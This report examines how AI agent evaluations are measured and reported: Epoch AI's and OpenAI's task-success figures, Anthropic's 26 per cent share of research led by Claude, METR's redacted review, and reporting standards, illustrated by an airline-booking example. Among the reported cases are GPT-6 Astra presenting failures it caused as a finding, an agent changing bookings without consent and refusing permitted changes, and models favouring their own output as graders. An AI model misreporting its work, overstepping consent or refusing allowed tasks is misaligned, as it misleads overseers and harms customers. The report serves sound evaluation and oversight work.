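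The graders scored each task against a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this doesn't make the models 65 per cent of a researcher, because Epoch AI could hand over a task only if a model met every requirement, and the unmet requirements tend to be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

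Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a second round in November, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. That is a large gap for two models that are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, although chance may account for part of it because there were so few tasks. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

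Two features of the test make the result look worse for the models than it is. Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. "None on any task" therefore covers only the tasks that remained. The models also had a single attempt without feedback, which is a hard test for anyone. Editors send back good employees' work too, and Hong and colleagues say only that they would have rejected or revised each piece.

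Those conditions are right for testing unattended work, though. The staff chose tasks from their own work, they knew what good work looks like, and nobody stepped in to help the agent. The result applies to one small organisation with high standards and gives little evidence of how an agent would cope in other settings, such as a service desk.

### OpenAI's 46 per cent

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title as September's. Of the research tasks that OpenAI staff delegated to agents and that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the report.

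The tasks were real ones that OpenAI's researchers decided were worth delegating. Using real tasks is a great advantage over a benchmark, but the count excludes work that nobody would trust to an agent, and the selection of tasks changed during the year. OpenAI acknowledges that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

The mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate because success varies so much with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of those that involved complex code for running finished models. If a company delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 20 to 50 per cent, its overall success rate would rise from 36 to 52 per cent with the same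 agents.

An AI system probably judged whether each task succeeded. In the September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If OpenAI calculated the November figure the same way, leaving out those tasks could distort it. Suppose the classifier was uncertain about 20 of 100 tasks and counted 37 of the other 80 as successes. The reported rate would be 46 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37 to 57 per cent. The uncertain tasks are unlikely to be a random sample, since a clear success is easier to confirm than a half-finished piece of research.

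In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. A figure that counts only unaided successes therefore leaves out much of the agents' usefulness. It may also understate their ability, because a run no longer counts as unaided if a researcher steps in when the agent is slow, even if the agent would have finished. Slowness accounted for 17 per cent of interruptions in Anthropic's data.

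OpenAI's staff also set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Researchers the company interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with those ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two October figures allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. A logistic curve through 46 per cent at about 2.8 hours and 35 per cent at about 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of the two ranges) crosses 50 per cent at about 2.2 hours. METR's highest time horizon for public models that autumn was 27 hours. The gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, because a curve through two points is crude and OpenAI's tasks included vague goals, missing context and impatient colleagues, which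 METR's tasks leave out. But someone deciding how long a task to give an agent without supervision should give more weight to the 2.2-hour figure.

### Anthropic's 26 per cent

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure is a share of work, not a success rate, so comparing it with OpenAI's 46 per cent doesn't show which company's agents are better.

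The choice of tasks distorts this figure less because Anthropic's percentage covers all of the company's research and development work. A task that people keep for themselves therefore lowers the percentage, whereas OpenAI's count would omit it. The index weights tasks by human working time. If Claude led one 26-hour task and people led 74 one-hour tasks, the index would be 26 per cent, although Claude had led only one of the 75 tasks.

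The definition also uses a threshold, so a small change in the division of labour can reclassify many tasks. If Claude's share of the work in a large group of tasks grew from 45 to 55 per cent, all of them would move from "led by people" to "led by Claude". This may explain part of the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a great many tasks would have had to be just below the threshold in February.

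Some of the ratings come from Claude. A model may not be neutral when it judges how much of the work a model did, and Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Ratings by staff who didn't know the purpose of the exercise would be more convincing, even if they covered only a sample.

Supervision involved making decisions as well as watching. In Anthropic's own example, a person set the task, and Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, which left the consequential decision to the engineer. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the engineer was an approver, so even the work that Claude "led" falls short of the highest level of autonomy.

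In an external assessment of a related question, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined benchmark tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

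The two numbers are consistent only if Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If progress is proportional to the work done, and the 26 per cent took people no time, staff could finish the whole workload in 74 per cent of the time. That is a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35, which is below METR's interval. If METR is right about the cause, most of the acceleration came from agents assisting with tasks that people still led.

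## What should a report of an agent evaluation contain?

OpenAI's 46 per cent and Anthropic's 26 per cent would be easy to misread if the companies hadn't explained what they counted. Benchmark developers often explain less. Zhu and colleagues audited ten agent benchmarks in 2025 and found that the developers of eight had not acknowledged weaknesses in design or implementation.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues complain that teams running agents on benchmarks rarely describe the scaffold and environment in detail. In their example, a prompt that works on OpenAI's own service may fail on Microsoft's Azure because a content filter blocks it, and the blocked run then counts as the agent's failure. A later team found that many of the original answers in BrowseComp, a test of web research, had changed or were no longer accessible. Readers need to know which service the testers used, and when, to distinguish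 such failures from an agent's mistakes.

Companies' safety reports have gaps as well. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. In a May review, METR judged that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail, and considered the results little evidence about the overall level of risk.

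### What the main proposals ask for

Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers has 13 items on reporting. Developers should publish the tasks and the harness, guard against contamination, and explain why the tasks measure the intended ability. If they can't remove a flaw, they should describe what they did about it and estimate how much it distorts the scores. The checklist also calls for tests of statistical significance, suitable baselines, and guidance on interpreting the results.

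In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance for people who run evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft. The last three of its nine practices cover reporting. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes them as quantifying uncertainty, sharing details of the evaluation, and qualifying claims. The details may include results for each task and transcripts of the runs. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating an agent's scaffold, budget and stopping conditions as part of the test protocol. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft treats internet access as an especially important choice, since an agent may find the answers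 online.

Other standards cover the documents that companies publish about their models. One is STREAM (ChemBio), a 2025 standard for reporting chemistry and biology evaluations, cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A company could follow it fully without publishing anything about how well its agents plan. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), released in July, contains templates that NIST is drafting for public documents about AI in general.

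The proposals largely agree on the basics. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. For tests of AI research systems, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends a similar list that adds the version of the data and the unit over which testers average their results.

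They differ more on openness and repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues encourage developers to publish their tasks, whereas ISED advises them to keep some private. The Princeton researchers who developed the twelve reliability measures told NIST that its draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want claims to specify whether the agent will assist a person or work alone, because 90 per cent accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but not for one that works alone.

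*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators. It excludes agents from its scope and refers readers to other work, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist, but much of its advice still applies to agent evaluations. For example, testers who adjust a prompt or a marking scheme should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

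None of these documents is binding. The closest thing to a legal requirement is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which, as the International Network notes, requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies sign the code voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. The requirement concerns the quality of the evaluation, so a company could meet it without publishing a full report. There is little evidence about who follows the voluntary advice. The 2025 audit found no benchmark that met all the reporting criteria, but it took place before NIST published its draft.

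### Ten things to report

The following table combines these proposals with the errors that earlier sections described. It also includes human help, because a claim of autonomy depends on how much help the agent received. Neither the checklist's reporting items nor ISED's minimum list includes human help.

| Item | What to state | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The ability, the kind of task and the conditions that the result covers | Treating success in a simulator as proof that an agent can run a service desk |
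| Model and scaffold | Exact versions, prompt, tools, settings, service provider and dates; other scaffolds tried | Crediting the model with a gain that came from the scaffold |
| Budget and attempts | Limits on tokens, time and money; actual cost; number of attempts and any feedback between them | Comparing an agent that had one attempt with one that had ten |
| Tasks | Who wrote them and when, how the testers chose them, and whether the answers are public | Mistaking a remembered answer for a solution |
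| Grader | How it works, and how often people overturn its passes and its failures | Treating every pass as a solved task |
| Baselines | Results for an agent that does nothing, a simple script and skilled people | Being impressed by a score that requires little ability |
| Uncertainty | Numbers of tasks and runs, a confidence interval, and any groups of related tasks | Declaring a winner when the gap may be luck |
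| Failures and rule-breaking | The main types of failure, and all known violations, including those in runs that passed | Missing a rare but costly kind of harm |
| Human help | Set-up, approvals, hints, repairs and restarts | Calling work unattended when a person rescued it |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who chose the tasks and who could edit the report | Reading a sales claim as an independent finding |

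To correct a score for grading errors, readers need separate error rates for passes and failures. Grading errors also affect other measures. The Princeton researchers point out that an agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Listing rule violations usually requires a person or another model to read the transcripts. Readers could not have told from the final accuracy scores alone how common wrong charges and refunds were in the Princeton team's τ-bench runs.

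### A claim rewritten

Suppose a company tells the airline: "Our agent plans autonomously and solves 72% of tasks." It has run the agent once on each of 200 tasks, and 144 runs passed. With invented details, a full report might read:

> We tested whether our agent can change and cancel bookings under one airline's rules. The airline's staff wrote 200 tasks in October 2026, each based on a different customer request, and have not published them. The tasks ran in a simulator in which a language model played the customer. The agent used the 3 October version of Model M and version 2.3 of our scaffold. We chose its prompt from three candidates, using 30 separate practice tasks. The agent had one attempt at each task, with no feedback from the grader and a limit of 500,000 tokens. Each run cost 40 cents on average. The agent passed 144 tasks (72 per cent; 95 per cent interval 66 to 78), as graded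 by a program that checked the final database. Two airline employees then reviewed random samples of 40 passes and 28 failures. They rejected 4 of the passes and accepted 2 of the failures, so we estimate that the agent solved about 67 per cent of the tasks (58 to 76). An agent that does nothing passed 15 per cent, and a script that always offers to cancel and rebook passed 40 per cent. Experienced staff solved 46 of the 50 tasks they tried. In 25 of the 56 failed runs, the agent booked the wrong flight or fare. In 17 it refused a change that the rules allow, and in 14 it ran out of tokens. The rules required the agent to ask the customer before every change, but in 9 runs, 6 of which passed, it changed a booking without the customer's consent. No employee helped the agent during a run, but we restarted six runs after the simulator crashed. We developed the agent, paid for the test and hope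 to sell the agent to the airline.

The corrected figure comes from the employees' review. They overturned 10 per cent of the passes they checked and about 7 per cent of the failures, so the estimated number of solved tasks is

144 × (36/40) + 56 × (2/28) ≈ 134,

or 67 per cent of 200. The margin of error grows from about 6 points to about 9, because the employees checked only 68 of the 200 runs and their sample may not be typical.

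The number in the company's original sentence is the correct pass rate on these tasks, but most of the words around it need changing. "Solves" should be "passes", since some passes were undeserved. "Tasks" should be "simulated requests to one airline", because the test included no other kind of work.

"Autonomously" overstates the result. The agent worked without help from staff, but only in a simulator where the customer was supposed to approve every change. The data don't show what would happen without that requirement, and the nine changes the agent made without consent are a reason for caution.

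The data don't support the claim that the agent "plans". A script that never looks ahead passed 40 per cent of the tasks, and the agent may have passed the others with a larger set of ready-made routines. To support that claim, the company would need tasks on which a planner and a routine behave differently, such as requests for an evening flight that is already full.

One run per task also can't show whether the agent would handle the same request equally well a second time. The company could still write a short, honest advertisement: "In a simulator, our agent passed 72 per cent of 200 airline requests, give or take 6 points. We estimate it solved about two thirds. We haven't tested whether it plans or can work unsupervised."

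### Expense, leaks and security

Most items in the table take little work to report, because the testers already know the model's version, the prompt and the budget. Human baselines, reviews of the grader and repeated runs take more time or money. In the example, reviewing 68 runs at 15 minutes each takes 17 hours, and running all 200 tasks four more times costs $320. The airline could easily justify both before letting an agent handle thousands of bookings.

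Repetition is harder to justify for a project like the $20,000 compiler, since five runs would cost $100,000. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's potential impact and risk. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A team that can't afford more runs can still report that it ran the task once and limit its claim to what one run can show.

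Publishing the tasks helps others check a result, but it can spoil the test, because later models may train on the answers. Transcripts carry the same risk, since they usually contain the task and often the solution. ISED recommends keeping some tasks private. It adds that developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce the risk substantially.

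Private tasks also help testers detect contamination. Suppose 50 of the 200 airline tasks had been public, and the agent had passed 45 of them but only 99 of the 150 private ones. The overall score would still be 72 per cent, but the agent would have passed 90 per cent of the public tasks and 66 per cent of the private ones. That 24-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Contamination would be a likely explanation unless the public tasks were easier, which the airline could check by having people try both sets.

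An outside organisation can hold the private tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. NIST is also working with OpenMined on ways to run evaluations on confidential data. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, software called PySyft lets researchers analyse such data without seeing it or getting a copy.

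Some details are dangerous to publish, such as instructions for cyberattacks. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the system's developers. For instance, if testers found a message that tricks the airline's agent into paying refunds, they could tell the public how often it worked and give the exact wording only to the developer and the airline.

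### Disclosing what a report withholds

Trade secrets are a harder problem because the company that wants to protect them usually also has an interest in the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one way to handle this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but did accept free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data.

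Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any findings depended significantly on it. At the top of its report, METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions themselves freely. METR quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

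Readers therefore know that the missing evidence exists, who removed it and why, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR's main figure for the acceleration was 1.9, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also limited the estimate to abilities on well-specified tasks. A news summary from AP (2026) omitted that limit when it said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. People who quote a number are more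 likely to include its limit if both are in the same sentence.

A company that can redact a report about itself may remove unfavourable evidence. METR's right to describe the redactions reduces that risk, and its reviewers have used their access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In a companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

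The outside review also showed how much Anthropic's public wording had left out. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to 2.

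A simpler form of disclosure is to list the non-public material the evaluator saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, lists an internal review, monitoring results, the survey questions and a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out.

The company in the airline example could disclose in a few sentences that it is withholding tasks: "We are keeping the 200 tasks private so that we can reuse them. Every score in this report depends on them. The airline's staff wrote them and have a full copy, and we have published 20 similar tasks as examples." Another airline could then ask the first whether the tasks were realistic. If nobody outside the company had seen the tasks, the other airline would have only the company's word for the 72 per cent.
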